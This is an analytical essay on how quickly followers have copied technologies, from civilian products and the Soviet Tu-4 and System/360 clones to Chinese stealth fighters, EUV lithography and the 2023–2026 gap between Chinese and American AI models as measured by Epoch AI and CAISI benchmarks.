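Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, studied 46 major product innovations and measured the time from a product's first sale until later competitors began to enter the market. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. They attribute most of the change to easier transfer of knowledge and skills between firms, which reduced the pioneer's cost advantage, and some of it to growing markets. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), a review, also concludes that competitors now seem to respond faster than they once did.

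The direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Forty-six products over a century is fewer than five per decade, so one or two very slow cases could have raised the early average considerably. The interval also includes any years in which other firms could have made the product but did not expect to profit from it.

Nuclear weapons, by contrast, took longer to replicate after 1970, as treaties and export controls made it harder for new programmes to get help. If Agarwal and Gort are right about why civilian lags shrank, those lags would stop shrinking wherever governments managed to block the transfer of knowledge and skills in the same way.

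### How long technologies take to reach countries

The longest estimate comes from Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, including railways, telephones, electricity and personal computers. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the lag was shorter for newer technologies. Few countries recorded when a technology was first used, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of its later growth curve. The 45-year average therefore depends on their model.

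Comin and Martí Mestieri extended this work in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018). They found that the lag between technologies arriving in rich countries and in poor ones had shrunk, while the gap in how intensively those countries used them had widened. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that widespread use of a technology matters more to national power than inventing it first.

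The 45-year average is a poor guide to how long a close rival would take to build a technology. It includes many poor countries that were not trying to build the technology, and a country that imported its first locomotive counts as having adopted railways.

Adoption can be slow even when firms are rich and the technology is already in use in their own country. Mansfield studied a sample of important new techniques in the American coal, steel, railway and brewing industries, and found that all the major firms generally took more than ten years to start using them. Owners of a technology can also choose to spread it faster. In the 1960s, about 27 percent of the technologies that American multinationals transferred to subsidiaries in developed countries were less than five years old. Between 1969 and 1978, the share was about 75 percent.

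### Why the figures differ

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield, 1985 | A firm decides to develop something | Rivals know of the decision | 12 to 18 months |
| Mansfield, 1985 | A firm has a new product or process | Rivals know how it works | about 1 year |
| Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner | An imitator starts applied research | The imitator puts its product on sale | 70 percent of the innovator's time |
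| Agarwal and Gort | A new product goes on sale | Later competitors start to enter | 33 years, falling to 3.4 |
| Comin and Hobijn | Somebody invents a technology | A country first uses it | 45 years |

These results are compatible. A rival may know how a product works within a year, need another three to build its own, and wait ten more because the market is too small. People in most countries may first use the product decades later. The third row is the most useful for a contest between two capable states, because it measures how long a determined follower needs once it starts. The first two rows help estimate when it could start.

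### What protected a lead

Levin and colleagues also asked executives how well different methods protected the advantage from an innovation. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000) put similar questions to 1,478 American industrial laboratories in 1994 for *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*. The executives rated each method on a scale from 1 to 7, while the laboratories gave the percentage of their innovations that each method had protected effectively.

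| Method | 1983 survey: products | 1983 survey: processes | 1994 survey: products | 1994 survey: processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head start | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |
| Learning faster from production | 5.1 | 5.0 | not asked | not asked |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 4.6 | 43% | 31% |
| Manufacturing capability | not asked | not asked | 46% | 43% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Patents | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |

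Economists call sales, service and manufacturing capabilities complementary assets, because a firm needs them to make money from an invention. In both surveys, patents protected inventions less well than a head start or these assets did. In the 1981 study, competitors had imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. A patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11 percent, though the figure for prescription drugs was about 30 percent. Drugs are unusual because it is much easier to prove that a rival has copied a molecule than that part of a complicated machine does the same job as a patented one.

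Secrecy works better for processes than for products, since a customer can take a product apart but cannot see inside the factory. Firms also seem to have relied on secrecy more over time. Of 33 industries that both surveys covered, none had secrecy among the two best ways of protecting products in 1983, but 24 did by 1994. Cohen and colleagues did not know why, though one manufacturer told them that secrecy had the advantage of being cheap.

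A head start can be valuable even if copying is quick. Levin and colleagues found almost no relationship between how long an innovation took to copy and how much executives valued being first. A pioneer can use a short lead to win customers and cut production costs, but the benefit may not last. *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry* covers 34 kinds of frequently bought consumer goods. In these markets, a longer head start gave the pioneer a larger market share advantage, but second entrants had eliminated that advantage after more than two decades.

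Slowing the spread of an idea to lengthen the innovator's lead can also leave society worse off. Jovanovic and Wang (2025) find this in *Idea Diffusion and Property Rights*, which models industries where patents do not work and innovators rely on lead time to recover their investment.

### What applies to rival states

The Soviet Union took about 1.1 times as long as the United States to build an atomic bomb, counting from the approval of a large effort to the first test. The ratio was about the same for the two-stage hydrogen bomb, counting from idea to test. Both figures are rough, but they are well above Mansfield's civilian average of 0.70, even though spies had helped the Soviet Union with the atomic bomb.

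The most likely reason is that a drug company copying another company's drug already has laboratories, factories and suppliers, while the Soviet Union still had to build a nuclear industry. The civilian ratio should therefore apply best to states that already make something similar to what they want to copy.

States have some advantages over firms in copying technology. A firm will usually give up if copying costs more than it can earn, while a state that fears for its security may keep going almost regardless of cost. Spies could also save a state some of the work, which Mansfield and his colleagues did not account for because they studied only legal imitation. But firms can often buy a licence, order the same machinery or hire a rival's engineers. A government under export controls may be unable to do any of these openly, so it is unclear whether a state would be faster overall.

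Patents and sales networks would give little protection against a rival state, which can ignore foreign patents and does not need to win over the leader's customers. Secrecy and manufacturing skill are more relevant, as is the finding that followers learn most through their own research. There may also be few capable followers, since executives in most industries thought that no more than five firms could duplicate a major innovation.

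Guided missiles were one of the few military products in the survey. Levin and colleagues found that they were very expensive to duplicate even though patents protected them poorly, presumably because such complicated machines are hard to reverse-engineer.

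## Copied bombers, computers, stealth aircraft and chip machines, 1944 to 2026

Complicated machines are hard to reverse-engineer, but a determined state can sometimes do it quickly. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29, the most advanced American bomber of the Second World War, and the copy flew 23 months later. China took about 20 years to put a stealth fighter into service, even though its hackers stole American plans along the way. Both countries knew a great deal about what they were copying, so access to the design cannot explain the difference in speed.

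### The Tu-4

The Soviet Union had concentrated on smaller aircraft during the war and had no modern long-range bomber. It asked the United States for 120 B-29s as wartime aid but received none, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). On 29 July 1944, a B-29 damaged in a raid on Manchuria landed at Vladivostok. Two more landed there later and a fourth crashed nearby. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews, eventually let them slip out through Iran, and kept the aircraft.

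Tupolev was already designing a bomber of his own, but he was behind schedule and it lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. Stalin gave him two years to copy the American one instead. He wanted an exact copy, since a change to one part would force changes to others.

Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart, kept a second as a reference and flew a third to gather data and train crews. The wreck supplied spare parts. The engineers measured, weighed, photographed and described every piece of the dismantled plane, down to the fasteners, and analysed what it was made of. About 900 factories and research institutes took part, and draftsmen made some 105,000 drawings.

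An exact copy was impossible because Boeing had specified aluminium sheet in fractions of an inch, while Soviet mills rolled it in metric thicknesses. For each part, the engineers had to work out how much strength it needed and then choose a sheet slightly thicker or thinner than the original. Always choosing the thicker sheet would have made the bomber too heavy. They kept the finished aircraft within one percent of its target weight, but this took a good deal of new design work.

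Soviet suppliers also had to make plastics, synthetic fabrics, lubricants and radar equipment that they had never produced before. The guns were probably the biggest problem. The B-29's crew fired them by remote control from pressurised cabins, using analogue computers to aim, and many of the switches and small parts were new to Soviet industry. At the first factory, in Kazan, thousands of workers learned new skills while working 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week.

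Tupolev did not have to copy the engine, the component that would later give Chinese designers the most trouble. Soviet factories had built American Wright engines under licence for years, and a Soviet engine developed from those designs was powerful enough, though it had some of the same early faults as the American engine, including fires.

He also had unusual power over his suppliers. When some lobbied to use their own parts or methods, he refused. The secret police had arrested him in 1937 on an absurd charge of selling an aircraft design to the Germans, and Lavrentiy Beria, who was enforcing the deadline, might have treated even a harmless change as treason.

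The first Tu-4 left the factory on 28 February 1947 and flew on 19 May. When three of them appeared at a Moscow air show that August, Western observers hoped they were the interned B-29s, until a passenger version also flew past. By 1950 the Soviet air force had more than 270 Tu-4s.

The B-29 first flew in September 1942, so the replication lag was about 56 months, with a starting delay of 33 months and a development time of 23. Boeing had taken about 25 months from the order for its prototypes to their first flight, only about two months longer than Tupolev took to copy the finished aircraft. This comparison understates the time saved by copying, because Boeing flew its prototype before many of the systems had been designed, while the first Tu-4 was a production aircraft built by an industry that had started much further back.

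Copying also left the Soviet Union with an aircraft that was already ageing when it arrived. Boeing's B-47 jet bomber first flew seven months after the Tu-4 did. The lasting gain was that Soviet factories could now make the materials and electronics of a modern aircraft. The Tu-4 also gave the Soviet Union a way to deliver its atomic bombs.

### The Soviet copy of System/360

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers that differed in speed but could all run the same programs. In the Soviet Union, 26 institutes and design bureaus worked on computers and more than 30 plants helped make them, but most of their machines were incompatible with one another, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, written by a former chief designer. In January 1967 a commission under the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn recommended that a new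 Soviet family, called Ryad, adopt the System/360 architecture. A computer's architecture includes the instructions it accepts and the way it handles data, so machines that share an architecture can run the same software.

Software was the main reason. In 1969 Dorodnitsyn reported that the Soviet stock of programs was about where the American stock had been in 1960. V. K. Levin, the engineer who led the pilot project, recalls in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that nobody in the country was seriously trying to write an original operating system of comparable quality. If the new machines matched IBM's closely enough, Soviet users could have IBM's operating systems, programming languages and database tools at once. In Soviet tests, programs written for System/360 had also needed a third to two-thirds as much memory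 as similar programs on existing Soviet machines.

Levin's engineers needed little secret information. IBM had to supply manuals to customers worldwide, and Soviet bookshops sold some of them in translation. The Soviet government also considered buying licences from the British company ICL or from Siemens in West Germany, whose machines had a similar architecture, but the foreign currency did not arrive in time. Talks with French companies also produced no agreement.

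It is less clear whether the engineers had an actual IBM computer. Time magazine reported that KGB agents had evidently smuggled one out of West Germany in the late 1960s. In his history, the chief designer complains of a lack of both documents and working models. The two accounts may be compatible. Levin says it was obvious by 1967 that the work could not continue without practical experience of real IBM machines, and a stolen computer would have been useful for testing software even if nobody copied its circuits. The Soviet machines had their own circuits and internal logic.

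The first of the Soviet machines, the ES-1020, passed its tests in 1971, about six years after IBM's first System/360 machines appeared. How long it took to develop depends on when the decision was made, and sources differ by about five years. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, says that a senior Soviet official leaked the decision around 1964, while the official history dates it to December 1969. Engineers were designing the machines from early 1968, so work certainly began before the official date. Development took roughly four and a half years if counted from the commission's recommendation in January 1967.

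The Soviet Union shared the project with its allies in Eastern Europe. The organisers counted 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 workers at 70 plants. The planners hoped to save time and effort and to make Eastern Europe less dependent on Western computers, according to a report held by the National Security Archive. But they had to divide the work among six governments. Hungary and Czechoslovakia insisted on their own machines, which were incompatible with the rest, and some countries duplicated each other's research.

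Soviet military inspectors supervised the designs, which made the computers heavier, slower to develop and more expensive. The armed forces then bought no more than a fifth of them. The chief designer thought the supervision did more harm than good, though he accepted that it had improved reliability.

The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* judged the project in serious trouble and at least three years late. By the time the ES-1020 passed its tests, IBM had announced System/370, the successor to the family the Soviet engineers were copying. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers (1978)*, a survey by N. C. Davis and Seymour Goodman, called the result backward by Western and Japanese standards but of considerable economic and technological importance.

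The new computers were not much faster than the best existing Soviet ones. The ES-1050, completed in 1973, could perform about 450,000 operations a second. Its designers had aimed for 500,000, which they considered equal to the BESM-6's speed. The BESM-6 was a Soviet computer that had passed its state tests in 1967. Users gained software and compatibility, which most of them needed more than speed.

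Software was easier to copy than hardware because a copied program works as well as the original, but it still took work. In the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, Levin credits a large intake of young graduates with getting IBM's software running on the new machines. Chips and disk drives needed pure materials and precise factories, and Western export rules kept the best equipment from the Soviets. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* put Soviet disk drives about ten years behind American ones and forecast no Soviet supercomputer before 1985. An American company had delivered the first commercial supercomputer in 1976.

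The software gap was already about nine years wide when the Soviet government made its final choice to copy IBM, and the institutes with the best designs of their own had shown little interest in building a compatible family of computers. Some critics blame the decision for the gap, arguing that it kept Soviet engineers busy following IBM. Copying made it very unlikely that the Soviet Union would get ahead, but it is harder to show that the country would have been closer behind without it.

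### Why complexity might protect the leader

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that copying weapons has become much harder since the late nineteenth century. They challenge the common belief that a rising power can catch up cheaply by letting others pay for the research. Globalisation and hacking have made foreign designs easier to obtain, but in their view the growing complexity of weapons has more than offset this.

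A follower gains from copying only if it can use foreign knowledge without a huge investment of its own, and only if it gets that knowledge while the weapon is still current. Gilli and Gilli argue that complexity makes both less likely. To use the knowledge, a country needs the laboratories, test sites, factories, skilled workers and past experience to understand and apply what others have done, which economists call absorptive capacity.

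A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Problems can multiply much faster than parts, because every part can interfere with others. A machine with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, or about 125,000 for 500 parts and 45 billion for 300,000. These figures exaggerate the difficulty, because most pairs never affect each other, and engineers divide machines into modules partly to keep it that way.

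Software has grown even faster. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 had 1.7 million and the F-35 has 5.6 million. Tolerances have also become tighter. In a jet engine, a difference of a tenth of a millimetre can matter, and three screws sticking out slightly from the surface can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

In the early twentieth century, a country could use its civilian factories to make weapons. Rolls-Royce, then a car maker, delivered a good aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. Gilli and Gilli argue that modern weapons need equipment and skills that no civilian company has. In their example, the John Walker spy ring helped the Soviet Union learn how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

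Later events weaken this example a little, because the Soviet Union was able to buy the missing capacity from foreign companies. In the early 1980s it bought suitable milling machines from the Japanese company Toshiba Machine, with controls from Norway's Kongsberg, in breach of Western export rules. It is disputed whether these machines were the reason later Soviet submarines were quieter.

The knowledge has also become more tacit and is spread over more people. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, the first American stealth attack aircraft, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so one defector can no longer know the whole design. Even the original builder can lose the skill. American engineers spent ten years and over $90 million relearning how to make a material for nuclear warheads, because the records were sparse and most of the people who had made it were gone.

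An ally's help does not solve the problem either. Japan built its F-2 fighter from the American F-16, with American cooperation and one of the world's best electronics industries. The F-2 was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much.

### German battleships and Chinese fighters

Gilli and Gilli test their argument on two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, which had a uniform battery of heavy guns and steam turbines for speed. It made every existing battleship obsolete. German shipyards had known about the idea of all-big-gun ships since 1903, but they kept designing ships of the older type until late 1905 because Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz feared that bigger ships would cost too much and lose him support at home.

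Germany still caught up in three to five years. Its first comparable battleship, the *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, 34 months after *Dreadnought*. It lacked turbines, but German companies were building good ones by 1910 or 1911. Six inches of armour from the steelmaker Krupp was about as strong as eight inches of one British type. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the Germans hit with 2.3 percent of their shells and the British with 2.45 percent.

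China tried to match the F-22, a stealth fighter that entered US service in 2005. China seemed to have every advantage that Germany had lacked. Western aerospace companies had set up joint ventures there, and Russia had licensed a modern fighter to China and trained Chinese workers. China had also obtained the wreck of an F-117 shot down over Serbia in 1999. According to Gilli and Gilli, Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including plans of American stealth fighters.

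China began work on a stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s and commissioned it in 2017. Gilli and Gilli doubt that it came close to the F-22. They say that its small forward wings and the shape of its sides and rear made it easier to detect, and that its flight control software had problems. Its engines were too weak. China spent about $22 billion on military jet engines between 2010 and 2015, yet the engine intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015. At an air show in November 2018, three of the four J-20s on display flew with Russian engines.

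China had similar trouble with less advanced aircraft. When it began building its own version of the Russian Su-27 fighter, its engines at one point reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours, compared with every 400 hours for the original. In 2016 China bought 24 upgraded descendants of the Su-27 from Russia.

Copying does not seem to have saved much money. Gilli and Gilli cite an estimate of $100 million to $120 million for each J-20, compared with $143 million for an F-22. These figures give a saving of 16 to 30 percent, although Gilli and Gilli report 14 to 20 percent. Even the higher range is small for an aircraft that they consider inferior. Copying did not save time either, since the United States had also taken about 20 years to develop the F-22.

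The dates of the thefts may explain part of this. The first of the three break-ins came about a decade into the J-20 project, and the last around the time the prototype began flying. Gilli and Gilli point out that later changes can do little to rescue a poor design. If China had already fixed the shape of its fighter when the stolen plans arrived, the J-20 is a weak test of what a follower could do with the same files from the start.

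They also cite a 2017 American study that found restarting F-22 production, six years after the line closed, would cost $10 billion. They treat this as the cost of copying one's own technology. But restarting a closed line means replacing tools and suppliers as well as skills, so the figure gives little indication of how much of the cost comes from lost knowledge.

### The replies

The article set off a long argument. Michael Horowitz, one of the scholars it criticises for underestimating how hard copying is, replied in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). The military analyst Robert Farley raised his own objections in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019).

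Farley thinks *Dreadnought* and the F-22 are different kinds of invention. Britain built *Dreadnought* by combining existing technologies, while stealth required new research. Japan and the United States had thought of the all-big-gun battleship before Britain but built theirs more slowly. He suggests that precision-guided weapons would be a better modern comparison because, like *Dreadnought*, they combine existing parts, and China has had more success with them.

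Germany's starting position also complicates the comparison. It had been building up its navy for 16 years when *Dreadnought* appeared, and it had Krupp's steelworks and a superior chemical industry. China in the 1990s had experience making only Soviet fighter designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Germany might therefore have caught up faster because it started less far behind, and with only two cases, we cannot separate that from the effect of complexity.

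Farley accepts the argument for the most advanced systems but notes that many dangerous weapons are much simpler. Dozens of industrial countries could build cruise or ballistic missiles, and whether they do is largely a matter of choice. He adds that Gilli and Gilli ignore export controls, patents and non-proliferation treaties, which may account for some of the delay they attribute to complexity. They also say little about legal arms sales, which may spread technology more effectively than hacking.

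In reply, Gilli and Gilli argue in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that there is little room for error, since even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. They also say China was behind in engines and aerospace software as well as stealth.

Much of the disagreement comes from two versions of the claim. Gilli and Gilli conclude in their article that China may well close the gap, but not at a fraction of the cost and time. *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019) says that China will be unable to steal its way to the top. Neither version means that copying is useless. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) describes China's whole approach to military technology as absorptive, based on reverse engineering, foreign purchases, theft and help from its own civilian companies.

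### Chinese fighters and engines since 2019

Events after 2019 support the modest version of the claim better than the bold one. China quickly expanded its J-20 fleet from a handful of aircraft. By 2025 most outside estimates put it at well over 200, more than the 187 F-22s that the US Air Force had received. A second Chinese stealth fighter, the J-35, appeared in public in 2024, and in September 2025 China released footage of one taking off from its newest aircraft carrier.

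The United States had stopped building the F-22 in 2011, so China was overtaking a fleet that could no longer grow. The United States had built about 1,000 of its newer stealth fighter, the F-35, by early 2024 and was still building more. Fleet size also doesn't show how well the Chinese aircraft would perform. No J-20 is known to have fought an American fighter, and both countries keep secret the data needed to compare their aircraft.

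The engines have improved more slowly. In 2021 China publicly flew J-20s with Chinese engines, versions of the older WS-10, three years after the display that used Russian ones. The engine intended for the J-20 from the start is the WS-15. Photographs suggest that a J-20 first flew with a pair of WS-15s in 2023, 18 years after the F-22's engine, the F119, entered service. At the end of 2025 outsiders could not say with confidence how many J-20s in service had the WS-15.

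China found no shortcut to a first-rate engine and had to learn by testing and failing, as earlier engine makers had, which is roughly what Gilli and Gilli would have predicted. But it built more than 200 fighters in the meantime, because an aircraft with a mediocre engine can still be useful. A lead in the hardest component protects the leader less if the follower is willing to field something worse in large numbers.

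In December 2024 people photographed two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft in flight. They do not look like copies of any known American design, which suggests that China's designers have moved beyond imitation in at least some areas. The photographs do not show that China is ahead, because the US Air Force had announced in 2020 that it had already flown an experimental aircraft for its own next fighter.

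### A Chinese lithography machine

The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which may be harder to copy than a stealth fighter. Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. EUV machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. They make this light by hitting tiny drops of molten tin with a laser tens of thousands of times a second. Because air and glass absorb the light, the machines must guide it through a vacuum with extremely smooth mirrors.

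Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has not allowed it to export them to China. Chinese chipmakers have had to use older machines with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. In 2023 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei sold a phone with a chip of the so-called 7-nanometre class, which the Taiwanese company TSMC had reached in 2018. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC made Huawei's chip on the older machines by exposing the same layer several times. This adds steps, and each extra step is another chance to spoil the chip.

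In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. According to its unnamed sources, former ASML engineers had built it by reverse engineering, partly from parts of older machines. About 100 recent graduates were taking lithography equipment apart, much as Tupolev's engineers had dismantled a B-29, and putting it back together while a camera filmed each desk.

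The prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. It was much larger than ASML's machine, and its builders were struggling to match the mirrors and other optics that ASML gets from the German company Zeiss. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. The report relied on anonymous sources, so even its claim that the light source fully works is somewhat uncertain.

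A machine that can generate EUV light is still far from ready for factory use. A commercial EUV machine prints more than 100 silicon wafers an hour, aligns each layer with the one below to within a few nanometres, and runs day and night with few breakdowns. ASML had its first EUV prototype in 2001, but chips made on its EUV machines did not reach the market in volume until 2019.

| Stage | ASML | China | Lag |
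|---|---|---|---|
| First EUV prototype | 2001 | early 2025 | about 24 years |
| Commercial chips made with EUV | 2019 | 2028 (official target) | 9 years |
| Commercial chips made with EUV | 2019 | 2030 (insiders' estimate) | 11 years |

The 24-year lag makes the Chinese effort look slower than it was. Reuters described the prototype as the result of a six-year programme. If serious work began in 2019, the starting delay was about 18 years and the development time about six, although Chinese institutes had done some research on EUV earlier. The lags in the last two rows are forecasts, based on the assumptions that China will need only three to five years to get from a prototype to useful chips, compared with 18 for ASML, and that a first working chip will soon lead to commercial ones. A follower can skip approaches that ASML tried and dropped, but three to five years is still optimistic.

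China seems to have acquired some of ASML's knowledge by hiring enough of its people, which counts somewhat against the idea that complex knowledge stays inside the organisation that created it. The optics fit that idea better, because China did not also get Zeiss's engineers and equipment, and no one had an easy substitute.

### What made copying fast or slow

Followers moved fastest when they already made something similar. Germany had built battleships for years, and Soviet factories already had an engine suitable for the Tu-4. When followers lacked the industry to make a component, as with Soviet disk drives or Chinese jet engines, they still faced years of work even with very good information about it. Having a complete machine to copy helped by settling arguments about the design, but followers still needed the factories to build it.

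The lags below include both the delay before a follower started work and the time it spent on development. Some followers had to match a whole machine, while others needed only one part of it.

| Original and copy | Lag | Knowledge the copier held | What held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMS *Dreadnought* and Germany's *Nassau* | 34 months between entries into service | Early reports of the design, long experience with battleships | Tirpitz's worries about cost, a late start on turbines |
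| B-29 and Tu-4 | 56 months between first flights, including 23 of development | Three flyable aircraft and a wreck | A late start, unfamiliar materials and electronics |
| IBM System/360 and ES-1020 | About 6 years from the first IBM machines to the first successful Soviet tests | Published manuals, IBM software, possibly a stolen computer | Weak chip and disk industries, Western export rules, management by six governments |
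| F-22 and J-20 | About 12 years between entries into service | Stolen plans, a wrecked F-117, foreign aircraft and training | Engines, software, the details of stealth |
| F119 and WS-15 jet engines | At least 18 years from American service to the first reported J-20 flight with two WS-15s | Foreign engines to study, though mostly older ones | Precision manufacturing, reliability |
| ASML's EUV machine and the Shenzhen prototype | About 24 years between prototypes, including about 6 of development | Former ASML engineers, parts from older machines | A late start, export bans, optics |

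## How far rivals have trailed in AI, 2023 to 2026

Chinese engineers completed a prototype EUV machine about 24 years after ASML did. Chinese AI companies follow their American rivals much more closely. Most estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones, and the broadest tests show a gap of about six to eight months.

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The leading American models are closed, so customers can use them only through a service the developer controls. The gap between the two countries is therefore very similar to the gap between open and closed models, as the research group Epoch AI points out.

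### From test scores to months

Researchers measure the gap with benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks that each model attempts. One benchmark is useful only for a while. Early models fail nearly all of it and later models pass nearly all of it, and in both cases the scores stop showing which model is better. Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

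expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if overlapping scores from other models link the tests they did take. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

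The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since the spring of 2024. A follower seven months behind should therefore trail by about nine points:

7 months × (15 points ÷ 12 months) = 8.75 points

Epoch AI calculates its published lags by comparing dates directly. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and finds the last date on which the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. In effect, the lag is the age of the oldest leading American model that China has not yet matched. It grows by one day each day and drops when a Chinese company releases a better model.

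By this method, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

That series ends with no Chinese model above OpenAI's o3. Scores in Epoch AI's later tables make it possible to time two more overtakings.

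| American model | Release | When a Chinese model first scored higher | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | May 2024 | 14 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | July 2025 (Alibaba's Qwen3) | about 7 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | January 2026 (Moonshot's Kimi K2.5) | about 9 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | April 2026 (Moonshot's Kimi K2.6) | about 8 months |

These lags are longer than the seven-month average because each is measured when the follower is furthest behind, just before it overtakes. The scores are also estimates. Kimi K2.5 beat o3 by less than a point, so a small revision could move the overtaking date by months.

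A single company's lead is usually shorter than its country's. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the index for about a year, while the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted little more than three months. Every model that topped the index through the end of 2025 was American, so these companies lost their leads to one another well before China caught up.

For open-weight models from any country, Epoch AI put the average lag from January to May 2026 at four months, or eight points on its index. Eight points is more than six months of progress at the recent rate, and the lag in months is shorter because it comes from a lenient test. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of them. When it required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six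 months. Six months is the better figure for when a follower has probably caught up, since four months only indicates when it might have.

Epoch AI thinks even these figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and the leading closed developers do not always release their best models.

### DeepSeek R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Many people concluded that China had caught up.

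R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index, above o1-mini at 136.6 but below the full version of o1 at 142.7. OpenAI had released o1 in December, 34 days before R1 came out. The gap of about three points was equivalent to nearly three months of progress at the rate of the time. DeepSeek's revised version of R1 came within a point of o1 at the end of May, and an Alibaba model passed o1 in July.

DeepSeek took about four months to learn to build the new kind of model, and another four to match the best example of it. Investors reacted to the first step. The episode shows why the time between two models' releases is a poor measure of a lag unless the models are about equally good.

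### The American government's test

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025 and found that they trailed the leading American models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested so far. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

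CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and a statistical method similar to Epoch AI's but simpler. A model with ability θ completes a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ). CAISI rescales the abilities so that each additional 200 points multiplies the odds of success by about three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, had 1,260 points and V4 had 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 completes half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

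| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Computer security challenges | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 90% | 6 |
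| FrontierScience | Science olympiad and research problems | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 |

DeepSeek's own report implied a lag of only about two months, because V4 was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. Two of the three large gaps in CAISI's results are on tests whose questions are not public. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or by training on similar problems. Tuning isn't needed to explain the small gaps on the mathematics tests, where both models score so close to 100 percent that no large gap is possible. But the gaps were also small on SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience, where both models had plenty of room to improve, so tuning probably accounts for some of the difference.

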